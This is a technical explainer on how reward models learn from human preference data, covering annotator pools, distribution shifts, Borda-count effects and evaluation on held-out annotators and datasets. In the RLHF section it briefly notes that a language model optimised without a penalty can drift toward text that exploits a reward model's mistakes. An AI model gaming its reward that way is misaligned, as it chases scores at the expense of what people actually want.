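# Making reward models work for annotators and preference data they were not trained on

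## Reward models, preference data and the people who label it

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it to predict which AI responses people prefer, then use its scores to steer a language model toward those responses. The training data are choices made by a particular group of people, called the annotator pool. The target population is the group whose preferences the model has to predict in use, and it is often made up of different people.

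*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of a public OpenAssistant reward model, trained on general preference data, with choices from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people in many countries. The model scored the preferred response higher 51.6% of the time for participants in Mexico and 54.5% of the time for those in Chile, compared with 50% expected by chance. After further training on other participants from the same country, its accuracy on participants excluded from training rose to 60.9% in Mexico and 60.0% in Chile, but fell from 64.1% to 61.8% in South Africa.

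The gain in Mexico may not come from learning Mexican participants' preferences, because the extra training also adapted the model to PRISM's prompts and short responses. A fairer control would have been the same amount of training on participants from another country. Whatever caused the gain, the original model was not reliable for people in Mexico.

### How people produce preference pairs

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label marking which one an annotator preferred. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a language model about anything they liked. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation. In a second task, workers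 tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike, as a plain choice of one reply over the other.

Other projects collect a rating for each response and make the pairs afterwards. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes how the UltraFeedback dataset pairs the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Either way, the label is relative, so two bad answers still make a valid pair, and the "preferred" one may just be less wrong than the other.

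The instructions given to annotators also matter. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, instead gave annotators detailed guidelines, including one to mark down replies in the wrong language. They collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes some of the pairs on which people really do differ, which a developer with a new population would most like to see.

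### From pairs to a score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the language model turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of numbers, φ(x, y), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them to produce the score, r(x, y). For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the list has 4,096 entries. Training adjusts the weights in the new layer and usually the language model too.

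Scores become predictions about choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss for one pair, with preferred response w and rejected response l, is

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)),

and training lowers the average of this over all pairs.

Suppose a scores 1.25 and b scores 0.40. The gap is 0.85 and e^(−0.85) is about 0.43, so the model gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.43), or about 70%, that a person prefers a. The loss is 0.36 if the annotator chose a and 1.21 if the annotator chose b. In the second case, training pulls the two scores closer together.

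The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.25 and 100.40 would give the same 70%, and adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes nothing. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't show that the first response is better.

### One score for everyone

That loss has no term for the annotator. Each training record holds only a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, so the model learns to give a response the same score no matter who reads it.

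If 100 people judge the same pair and 70 choose a, the average loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.70, which means a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 again. The model learns this gap whether each person would pick a seven times out of ten, or 70 people always pick a and 30 always pick b. In the second case, the model is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority, which its overall accuracy of 70% does not show. If the model is then used on a group with the proportions reversed, its accuracy falls to 30%, though no individual has changed their mind. *PAFO* (2026), a proposal for fairer personalised reward models, calls the model trained on pooled data "majority-oriented".

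Pooling does not always do so much harm, though. Different people ask different questions, so a model can learn which answers suit the people who tend to ask a given question without being told who they are. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after their original ratings and had them compare several language models blind. Participants preferred a model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings to a generic one, and a model tuned to each person's own ratings did only marginally better than the pooled one. The study tested language models, not reward models, and its pool was unusually diverse, but the result is a reason to check that averaging is the problem before trying to fix it.

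### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the quantity they maximise is

expected r(x, y) − τ · KL(new model, starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' response probabilities have moved apart and τ sets the size of the penalty. Without it the language model can drift toward text that exploits the reward model's mistakes and is no better to read.

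The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N responses, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the top one. Bai and colleagues call this rejection sampling and mostly used N = 16.

Both uses assume that score gaps match real choices. Bai and colleagues tested this on held-out comparisons from their own workers. A model trained on helpfulness data alone predicted percentages very close to the observed ones, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. They wrote that users should prefer the tuned model at the predicted rate "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution" and the scores stay within the range tested.

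### Two measures of accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count a tie as half a correct pair. Random scores get 50%.

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model gives its top score to the response that people judged best out of N. Random scoring would get 1/N, or 25% with four responses. This measure is closer than pairwise accuracy to the task in best-of-N sampling, and it cannot be calculated from pairwise accuracy alone. If a reward model ranks the best response above each of the three others 70% of the time, its best-of-four accuracy would be 0.7³, or 34%, if the errors were independent. In practice it is usually higher, because all three comparisons share the best response's score,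 but it cannot exceed 70%.

Neither measure has an obvious threshold for a good score. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues considered poor. When people disagree that much, even a perfect reward model cannot get near 100%. The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any single ranking could reach given the disagreement. Until someone estimates it for Mexican participants, it is hard to say whether 60.9% is mediocre or nearly as good as possible.

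### Three kinds of reward model

The model described so far, with a layer that outputs one number, is a scalar reward model. It is the standard kind.

A second option is to prompt a language model to act as a judge by showing it the prompt and the responses, describing what counts as good, and asking for a verdict. One variant asks whether a response is good and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. An off-the-shelf judge has no identifiable annotator pool, so it is hard to say whose preferences it predicts, but a developer can change its criterion by rewriting that description. Some developers also train such models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared the types of reward model on creative writing in English and Chinese. Scalar models averaged 52.7%, no better than chance, and the reasoning models did substantially better.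 However, one of the scalar models, AceMath-7B, is meant for mathematics and scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry, so the comparison reflects what each model was trained for as much as its type.

The third kind comes as a by-product. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the result defines a score anyway:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)).

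Here π is the trained model's probability of writing the response, π_ref is the starting model's, and β is a fixed constant. A response scores high if training has made it more probable. Razin and colleagues trained scalar and implicit reward models from the same six language models, with the same data and the same loss. The implicit models did worse when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, because they rely more on the exact words. When the test moved to mathematics and code, they did as well as the scalar models or better. The common summary that implicit rewards generalise badly is therefore true of changes in wording but doubtful for changes in subject.

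### Five datasets and who labelled them

This research relies on a few public datasets, and most preference data comes with little information about who labelled it. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of reward models and African American Language, criticizes this lack of information. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

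Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, came from a narrow pool of annotators. Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. None of the 28 regular workers who later answered a demographic survey was over 54.

HelpSteer3 has 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, but annotators work on particular subsets, and the mix of countries differs between them. In the general-purpose subset, 85% of annotators were in the United States, Britain or Canada, while in the coding subset 35% were in India or Egypt. A reward model trained on the whole set therefore learns about code and about everyday questions from rather different people.

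For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a safety dataset from Peking University, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected 166,800 preference labels from a team of over 28 annotators working jointly with AI. Part of the data has separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts, and three small models from the Llama family wrote all the responses. GPT-4 did all the labelling for UltraFeedback, with no human annotators. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to sound like it.

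| Dataset | Annotators | From where | Record of who labelled | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, a few of them very prolific | US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, plus hires through Upwork | Group demographics from an anonymous survey | Bai and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3 | Over 6,400 vetted annotators | 77 countries and regions | Country shares for each subset | Wang and colleagues |
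| PKU-SafeRLHF | Over 28 people, jointly with AI | Team assembled by a Peking University group | Size of the team | Ji and colleagues |
| PRISM | 1,500 crowdworkers | 75 countries of birth | Pseudonymous ID and personal profile for each rating | Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* |

PRISM is the one that ties each rating to a person, and most of the evidence about populations rests on it. Participants first filled in a survey on their background, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. Each then held up to six conversations: two on anything, two on something that mattered to them, two on something controversial where they live. They wrote their own opening prompts, saw replies from up to four of 21 language models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" with no guidelines about what good meant. The conversation continued with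 the winner. This gave 68,371 ratings, all collected in late 2023, from which *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) derives about 57,900 preference pairs. (The newer Community Alignment dataset yields 137,000.)

The results changed depending on who took part. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often people preferred them. Mistral's 7B model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this variation is chance, since the top ten also changed considerably between random samples of 100 people. Some may be due to subject matter, because people in different places brought up different topics. But when religious and irreligious participants asked the same thing, such as whether God exists, their preferences still differed from person to person.

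PRISM's design limits its use for testing reward models. All participants speak English and work through the same crowdwork site, and the sample leans White, Western and educated. The models were told to keep their replies under 50 words, far shorter than most replies in use. Only one person judged each set of replies, so PRISM does not directly measure how often two people would disagree about the same pair. The numbers per country are also small. Britain and the United States have census-matched samples of 300 each, which leaves about 900 people for 33 other country studies, or 27 each on average. Oh and colleagues held out 15% of each country's participants for testing, which is about four people in a country with 27 participants. Their seven countries had more data than most, but a few unusual participants could easily produce a drop of two points like the one in South Africa.

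## Working out what will differ between labelling and use

The OpenAssistant reward model did little better than chance at predicting Mexican participants' choices. The participants, the prompts, the very short replies and the rating slider without guidelines were all new to the model. Any of these differences could have lowered its accuracy, and each calls for a different remedy. Listing them before running any tests takes little time and helps a developer choose tests that can separate the causes.

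### The four parts of a preference record

Every record in a preference dataset combines a person, a prompt, two responses and a choice. With c for the person, x for the prompt, y and y′ for the responses and ℓ for the choice, the probability of a particular record is

P(c) · P(x given c) · P(y, y′ given x) · P(ℓ given c, x, y, y′).

Labelling and use can differ in who judges, what they ask, which responses they see, and how they choose given the other three. When people write their own prompts, the prompt depends on the person. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get replies full of jargon, and like such replies more than other users do. Replacing the experts with lay users would change both the questions and the preferences.

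Each kind of shift is a change in one of the four factors while the others stay fixed.

Prompt shift is a change in what people ask. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) studies it by training reward models on comparisons of Reddit post summaries, then testing them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same labellers judged both sets, so the main change was the text to summarise.

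Response shift is a change in the models or styles that produce the responses. To create this shift, Lin and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3 8B, and had GPT-4 label them by UltraFeedback's original procedure. Keeping the labeller fixed is easy with an AI judge, but a developer using human annotators has to bring back the same people. Response shift also happens during RLHF, because the language model changes as it trains and may soon write responses unlike the ones annotators compared.

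Population shift is a change in who judges, with each person's preferences unchanged. It occurs, for example, when a company trains on teachers' choices and then sells its product to students. Other shifts usually occur at the same time, since students also ask different questions.

Criterion shift occurs when the same people apply a different standard. PKU-SafeRLHF is close to a pure case because Ji and colleagues had their team judge the same response pairs separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The team can prefer one response for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Under the guidelines of *BeaverTails* (2023), a sibling dataset, accurate step-by-step instructions for something dangerous still count as helpful.

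The effect on a reward model can be large. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained one model on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels and another on its harmlessness labels. On the helpfulness test pairs, the helpfulness model scored 72.6% and the harmlessness model 49.5%. Some of that gap is probably due to prompt shift because, as Bai and colleagues note, conversations in the helpfulness task moved in a beneficial direction and those in the harmlessness task moved in a harmful one.

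### Telling a changed criterion from noise

People do not always repeat their own choices, so two rounds of labelling can differ even when the annotators' standards have not changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. A developer who suspects that annotators' standards changed between January and June therefore needs a baseline for this inconsistency, such as pairs that the same people judged twice within a few days.

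Annotators may also be answering different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may be consistent, so asking again will not expose the problem, and in the data it looks like a difference in preferences. Clearer instructions might remove it, but they would not remove a real difference in values. *Safe RLHF* (2023) provides some evidence for this. Its crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness alone and 67% on safety alone, but only 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

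Dropping unreliable annotators can introduce a population shift before the model is trained. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The removal probably reduced noise, but it also changed who was judging.

### Public datasets differ in several ways at once

The easiest test of a reward model is to train it on one public dataset and measure its accuracy on another. This shows whether accuracy falls but reveals little about why. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. Prompts average 565 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, while preferred responses average 389 and 56. The judges range from single crowdworkers to GPT-4. Moving between any two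 of these datasets changes the prompts, responses, judges and criterion all at once.

A drop in accuracy on a new dataset can partly reflect a harder test. Le and colleagues mostly studied reward models trained on a weaker model's labels, but they also trained some on the original labels for comparison. One of these, based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on HelpSteer3, scored 79.3% on new HelpSteer3 pairs and 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, a drop of 18.3 points. The same language model trained on Anthropic's own data scored only 72.6% on the Anthropic pairs. About 6.7 points of the drop therefore reflect a harder or noisier test, and the other 11.6 are the loss from training on a different dataset. Some of that loss may be due to the amount of training data, since Anthropic's training set is more than six times larger. The average loss across all moves between datasets of the same category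 was 5.2 points.

Even the word "chosen" means different things in different datasets. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check whether responses were safe, and it classified the chosen response as unsafe in 82.2% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 6.6% of HH-RLHF pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means the safer of two responses, both of which may be dangerous. In HH-RLHF, the rejected response was safe 87.2% of the time, and was sometimes a refusal that lost because it was less helpful. These criteria explain only part of the difference. Many of PKU-SafeRLHF's prompts deliberately ask for something harmful, and Ji and colleagues avoided chat models when generating the responses, so annotators often had no safe option to choose.

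### A population shift in numbers

Suppose a prompt has a detailed answer and a short one. People in group 1 choose the detailed answer 80% of the time, and people in group 2 choose it 30% of the time. If the annotator pool is 80% group 1 and 20% group 2, the share of choices for the detailed answer is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

As in the earlier 70/30 example, training settles on a score gap of +0.85, here in favour of the detailed answer. Now suppose the target population has the proportions reversed:

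0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40.

For these people, the correct score gap between the detailed and short answers is ln(0.40/0.60), or −0.41. The trained model still scores the detailed answer higher, so it agrees with only 40% of their choices, even though no individual's preferences have changed. A model that scored the short answer higher would agree with 60%, the noise ceiling for this population.

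The model's probabilities are also worse on the new population than giving every pair a 50% chance. Its average loss is 0.87, compared with 0.69 for the constant 50% prediction and 0.67 for the best single set of scores.

Smaller changes in the mix matter less. If group 1 has share s, the detailed answer gets 0.3 + 0.5s of the choices, which is more than half as long as s is above 0.4. With equal groups, the model's accuracy falls from 70% to 55%, but no single ranking could do better. Retraining on the new population's labels would correct the predicted probabilities without changing which answer wins, so a developer using best-of-N sampling would gain nothing from it on this prompt.

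To do better than a single ranking, the model needs information about who is asking. In the 20/80 population, a model that gave group 1 the detailed answer and group 2 the short one would match 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 72%, of choices.

A shift can also leave the overall rate unchanged. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time and has a working camera. Later it starts on the left 30% of the time, but the camera mirrors the image, so "left" still appears in 70% of its observations. The same can happen with preferences. Suppose the population flips to 20/80 and new instructions to reward thoroughness raise the two groups' rates to 90% and 65%. The overall rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.65, which is 70% again, though both the people and the criterion have changed.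 The old model would still do well on this pair, but perhaps not on pairs where thoroughness matters less.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

The model in this example fails because it has no input for the group. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It could be the annotator's identity, the objective in the instructions, or the day of the week.

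They proved that when hidden context affects the choices, ordinary pooled training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating another response, taken over all annotators and rivals. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give each response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also sets out the reasoning. When the training loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so sorting responses by score gives the same order as sorting them by win rate.

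An option's win rate depends on which other options it is compared with. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people compare three colours. Two prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green.

| | Wins against red | Wins against green | Wins against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
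| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red comes first, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these comparisons puts red about 0.3 above blue, which implies that people would choose red over blue 58% of the time. The true figure is 40%. If nobody had been shown green, blue would have won by three to two.

If the colours are responses to a prompt, green is a weak response that hurts one rival more than the other. If the language model wrote fewer such responses, the dataset would have a different winner, even with the same people, the same preferences and unlimited labels.

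Real datasets sample responses unevenly, so the Borda count weights each rival by how often it appears. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups and three responses, where raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This small change is enough because those two are almost tied in direct comparison, at 49.8% to 50.2%. Near-duplicates can have a similar effect. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding close copies of an existing response can significantly change the scores that standard training produces. Filtering out similar responses before labelling, as Ji and colleagues did for PKU-SafeRLHF, should reduce this problem.

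Some reward models depend little on which responses their developers sampled. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit to the observed choices, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If one set of scores fits all the choices, the weights make no difference with enough data. They matter when no set of scores fits, as in the colours example. Blue beats red, so any single set of scores that fits this result would have blue beat green by more than red does, but red beats green unanimously and blue beats it only three to two.

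Pooled comparisons also lose information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant trained on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of value from seeing this information and 20% gain 10. Students gain 1.2 units on average, but four out of five comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the assistant learns to omit it.

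A better algorithm cannot solve this with the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons cannot always identify which response has the higher average value. Procaccia and colleagues showed that such comparisons cannot determine the average strength of preference, even with two annotators who each follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If both choose a response 70% of the time, their average score gap is 0.85. If one chooses it 99.9% of the time and the other 40.1%, the average gap is 3.25, but the pooled rate is still 70%.

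### What more data from the old pool can fix

Prompt shift and response shift are the easier shifts to handle, because the old annotators can label the new prompts, or responses from the new model, provided their preferences are a fair guide to the target population's. More labels on the old prompts and responses help less. Pukdee and colleagues point out that the data define a preference only for pairs that someone compared, and that the model's preferences on other pairs depend on how it happens to generalise.

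The original annotators can also cover a change in criterion that comes from new instructions, but they have to judge again under those instructions. Collecting more of their answers to "which is more helpful?" is no substitute for asking them "which is safer?"

Population shift is harder. In the two-group example, more labels from the same pool only make the 70% estimate more precise. Suppose the developer knows that the pool is split 80/20 and the target population 20/80, but the records do not show which group gave each label. If group 2 never chooses the detailed answer, group 1 must choose it 87.5% of the time to produce the 70%. If group 2 always chooses it, group 1 must choose it 62.5% of the time. The target population's rate could then be anything from 17.5% to 92.5%, so the developer cannot tell from the old labels which answer that population prefers. If the records did include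 each annotator's group, the developer could reweight the old labels to get the 40%. Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that each group has judged the relevant kinds of prompt and response.

Majority voting hides the split further. If three people from the pool judge each pair and the project keeps only the majority's choice, the detailed answer wins 78% of the time instead of 70%. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority voting can under-represent some social groups and build that bias into models trained on the resulting labels.

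The hardest case is a new group that nobody in the pool resembles. The same training data could be consistent with new people who choose the detailed answer over the short one 80% of the time, or with new people who choose it 20% of the time. Any training method would produce the same model in both cases. If that model favours the detailed answer, it is right 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, and the reverse holds if it favours the short one. No method can guarantee better than 50% accuracy without some information about the new people's criteria. Even a few labels from them would help, and so might a good reason to think that they resemble someone already in the pool.

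This limit applies only where people might disagree. Nearly everyone prefers a correct sum to a wrong one, and a reward model that has learned this from one group will probably predict it correctly for another. The share of a target population's use made up of cases where nearly everyone agrees has to be measured, and it will differ between a coding assistant and one that people ask about religion.

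### A checklist to fill in before testing

A developer should answer each question below twice, once for the training data and once for the intended use, and write "unknown" where they don't know. The example is a reward model trained on HH-RLHF for use with PRISM's participants in Mexico. The two columns differ in every row except the last, where both answers are unknown, so a low score with those participants could not be attributed to any one difference.

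| Question | Training data: HH-RLHF | Intended use: PRISM participants in Mexico | What a difference means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges, and in what proportions? | US workers on Mechanical Turk and hires through Upwork; early on, about 20 people gave most of the labels | English-speaking crowdworkers in Mexico | Population shift |
| Who writes the prompts, and about what? | The workers: open-ended requests, and attempts to provoke harmful replies | The participants: anything, including personal values and local controversies | Prompt shift |
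| Which models write the responses, how long are they, and how many does each person compare? | Anthropic's own models; two replies at a time | 21 models told to stay under 50 words; up to four replies at a time | Response shift, and possibly a different Borda winner |
| What question do people answer, under what instructions, and when? | Which reply is more helpful, or more harmful; 2022 or earlier | How good each reply is, from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines; late 2023 | Criterion shift |
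| How do judgements become pairs? | Researchers dropped the weakest preferences | Researchers derive pairs from separate ratings | A change in accuracy that may have nothing to do with preferences |
| Do the records link each label to a person? | No, only group demographics from an anonymous survey | Yes, through a pseudonymous ID and a profile | Without this link, nobody can reweight the old labels by group |
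| How often do people repeat their own choices? | Unknown | Unknown | Without a baseline, noise can pass for a criterion shift |

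## Testing on annotators and datasets held out of training

A reward model should be tested on data that differs from its training data in the same ways as the data it will be used on. If the model has to work for new people, the test needs people whose labels were not used in training. The usual random split of preference pairs is an easier test.

### Four ways to split the data

| Kept out of training | What the test accuracy estimates | How training data can leak into the test |
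|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Accuracy on more choices by the same people | One person's pairs, conversations and even responses fall on both sides |
| Whole annotators | Accuracy on new people from the same pool | Different people judged the same prompts or responses |
| Whole groups, such as a country | Accuracy on a group missing from the pool | The developer picks settings by looking at the held-out group's results |
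| Whole datasets | Accuracy when people, prompts, responses and instructions all change | Both datasets took prompts from the same public source |

Splitting PRISM's preference pairs at random can leak information about the test pairs into training. A participant who rates four replies to one prompt produces up to six pairs. If a developer randomly puts 80% of all pairs into training, a test pair from a set of six has a 99.97% chance of having at least one of the other five in the training data. Sometimes the training pairs determine the test answer, because a participant who rated A above B and B above C must have rated A above C.

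This leak can raise the accuracy of even a standard reward model, which isn't told who the annotator is, because people return to the same subjects and the prompt for a later turn usually contains the earlier turns. A personalised reward model fits some of its parameters to each person, so a random split measures its accuracy only on people in its training data.

To test a reward model on unseen annotators, researchers can assign each person to training or test and keep all of that person's preference pairs in the same set. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, did this with PRISM, putting 1,113 participants (21,474 pairs) in training and 278 (5,402 pairs) in test. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 64.0% on the unseen annotators. Personalised models also need a few labels from each test person for fitting. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*,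 trained on 1,232 PRISM participants and held out 139 others, with about 14 pairs each, for fitting and testing. Each held-out person's pairs need to be split by conversation, so that pairs from the same conversation are not used for both.

Accuracy on unseen PRISM annotators can vary widely between studies. Raj's smaller comparison model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored about 61%. Rezk and colleagues started from the same language model and reached 77.9% with ordinary pooled training, measured on part of their test data. The two projects built and sampled their preference pairs separately and trained differently, which probably explains the gap, so a PRISM accuracy is hard to interpret without those details.

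Holding out a whole group is a harder test than holding out individuals, and it has to be repeated with different groups. A model trained without Mexican participants may do well in Mexico, but the result may differ when Chilean participants are held out instead. The developer also needs a third set of people for choosing settings such as the number of training passes. Otherwise, the final accuracy partly reflects choosing the version that happened to suit the test group.

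Prompts can also leak between evaluations. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* mostly from unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots, and checked them for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. Many earlier reward model benchmarks reused prompts from such evaluations, which makes any agreement between the two hard to interpret.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

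Le and colleagues ran the most systematic cross-dataset test so far. They used three helpfulness datasets (Anthropic's helpfulness data, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic's harmlessness data, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained each reward model on one dataset, then tested it on that dataset's own test pairs and those of the other two in its category. They used no data from those other two datasets for training or tuning.

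Their main question was about weak supervision. A small "teacher" model learned from the original labels on half of the training data and then labelled the other half. A larger "student" learned only from the teacher's labels. Three metrics compare the two:

- Weak-to-Strong Raw Gain (WRG) = student's accuracy at home − teacher's accuracy at home
- Absolute OOD Gain (AOG) = student's accuracy on the target − teacher's accuracy on the target
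- Net Transfer Score (NTS) = AOG − any accuracy the student lost at home relative to the teacher

"Home" is the training dataset. If the student did at least as well as the teacher on it, nothing is subtracted and NTS equals AOG.

Take SEAM, a method in which the strong model writes out reasons for and against each response and the weak model makes the final choice of label. With HelpSteer3 as home, the Llama teacher scored 74.03% on HelpSteer3 and 52.96% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. The SEAM student scored 58.36% and 62.91%. So

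WRG = 58.36 − 74.03 = −15.67

AOG = 62.91 − 52.96 = +9.95

NTS = 9.95 − 15.67 = −5.72.

The negative score is a failure for a developer who needs the model to work on both datasets. But NTS counts a point lost on the original dataset the same as a point missed on the target. Plain training on the teacher's labels got a better NTS, +1.46, while scoring only 54.42% on the Anthropic pairs, 8.5 points below SEAM. For a developer who will serve only the target population, SEAM is the better choice here, and the raw accuracies are a better place to start than any of the three metrics. AOG also overstates how well a student did when its teacher was close to guessing, as this one was.

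Weak labels hurt the students less than the move to a new target did. Le and colleagues compared each student with a model of the same size trained on the target's own original labels. Students trained with the plain method scored 6.37 points lower on average. Weak labels accounted for 1.15 of those points, and the other 5.22 remained when the original "gold" labels replaced the teacher's labels on the students' own training data. Across the four training methods, weak labels lowered scores by between 0.23 and 2.83 points, with the smallest drop for a method that keeps the student's internal representations close to the starting model's.

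The gold-label results are useful to anyone training an ordinary reward model. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B on helpfulness:

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The fair comparison is down a column, where the test pairs stay the same.

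The loss varies widely around the 5.22-point average. Over both model families, training on a different dataset lowers scores by an average of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. In some cases there is no loss. The Llama model trained on RAIL scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 89.3%, even though it had over three times as much training data. The score from training on the target's own data is therefore a reference point rather than an upper limit.

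Le and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets differ in several ways at once, so the results do not show how much accuracy a model would lose if only the annotators changed. A cross-dataset test is best used to detect possible problems with generalization.

### High accuracy for the wrong reason

Good transfer can be misleading. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built an early testbed of 69 distribution shifts and kept the 15 hardest as a benchmark. At first the results looked excellent. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge answers about Python programming was right on 84% of questions about US history.

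Part of the explanation was that the reward models tended to favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. In most of the test sets, the better answer was also the more predictable one. The researchers then wrote cases where the better answer was less predictable. In one, the instruction is to name, without using capitals, an animal that barks, even though using capitals would earn $100. Models trained on ordinary instructions often failed on examples of this kind, apparently because they favoured the reply a person on the internet might give. The models are old now, but the method is still good, because a test set needs pairs in which the suspected shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

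GENIES also divided a model's accuracy on the target by the accuracy it could reach after training on target data, and called the ratio elicitation. For the move from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's helpfulness pairs in the table above, that would be 61.0/72.6, or 84%. This overstates the transfer, because random guessing would get 50/72.6, or 69%. Subtracting the 50% baseline from both accuracies gives 11.0/22.6, so less than half of the achievable improvement over chance transferred.

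### Preferences written into the prompt

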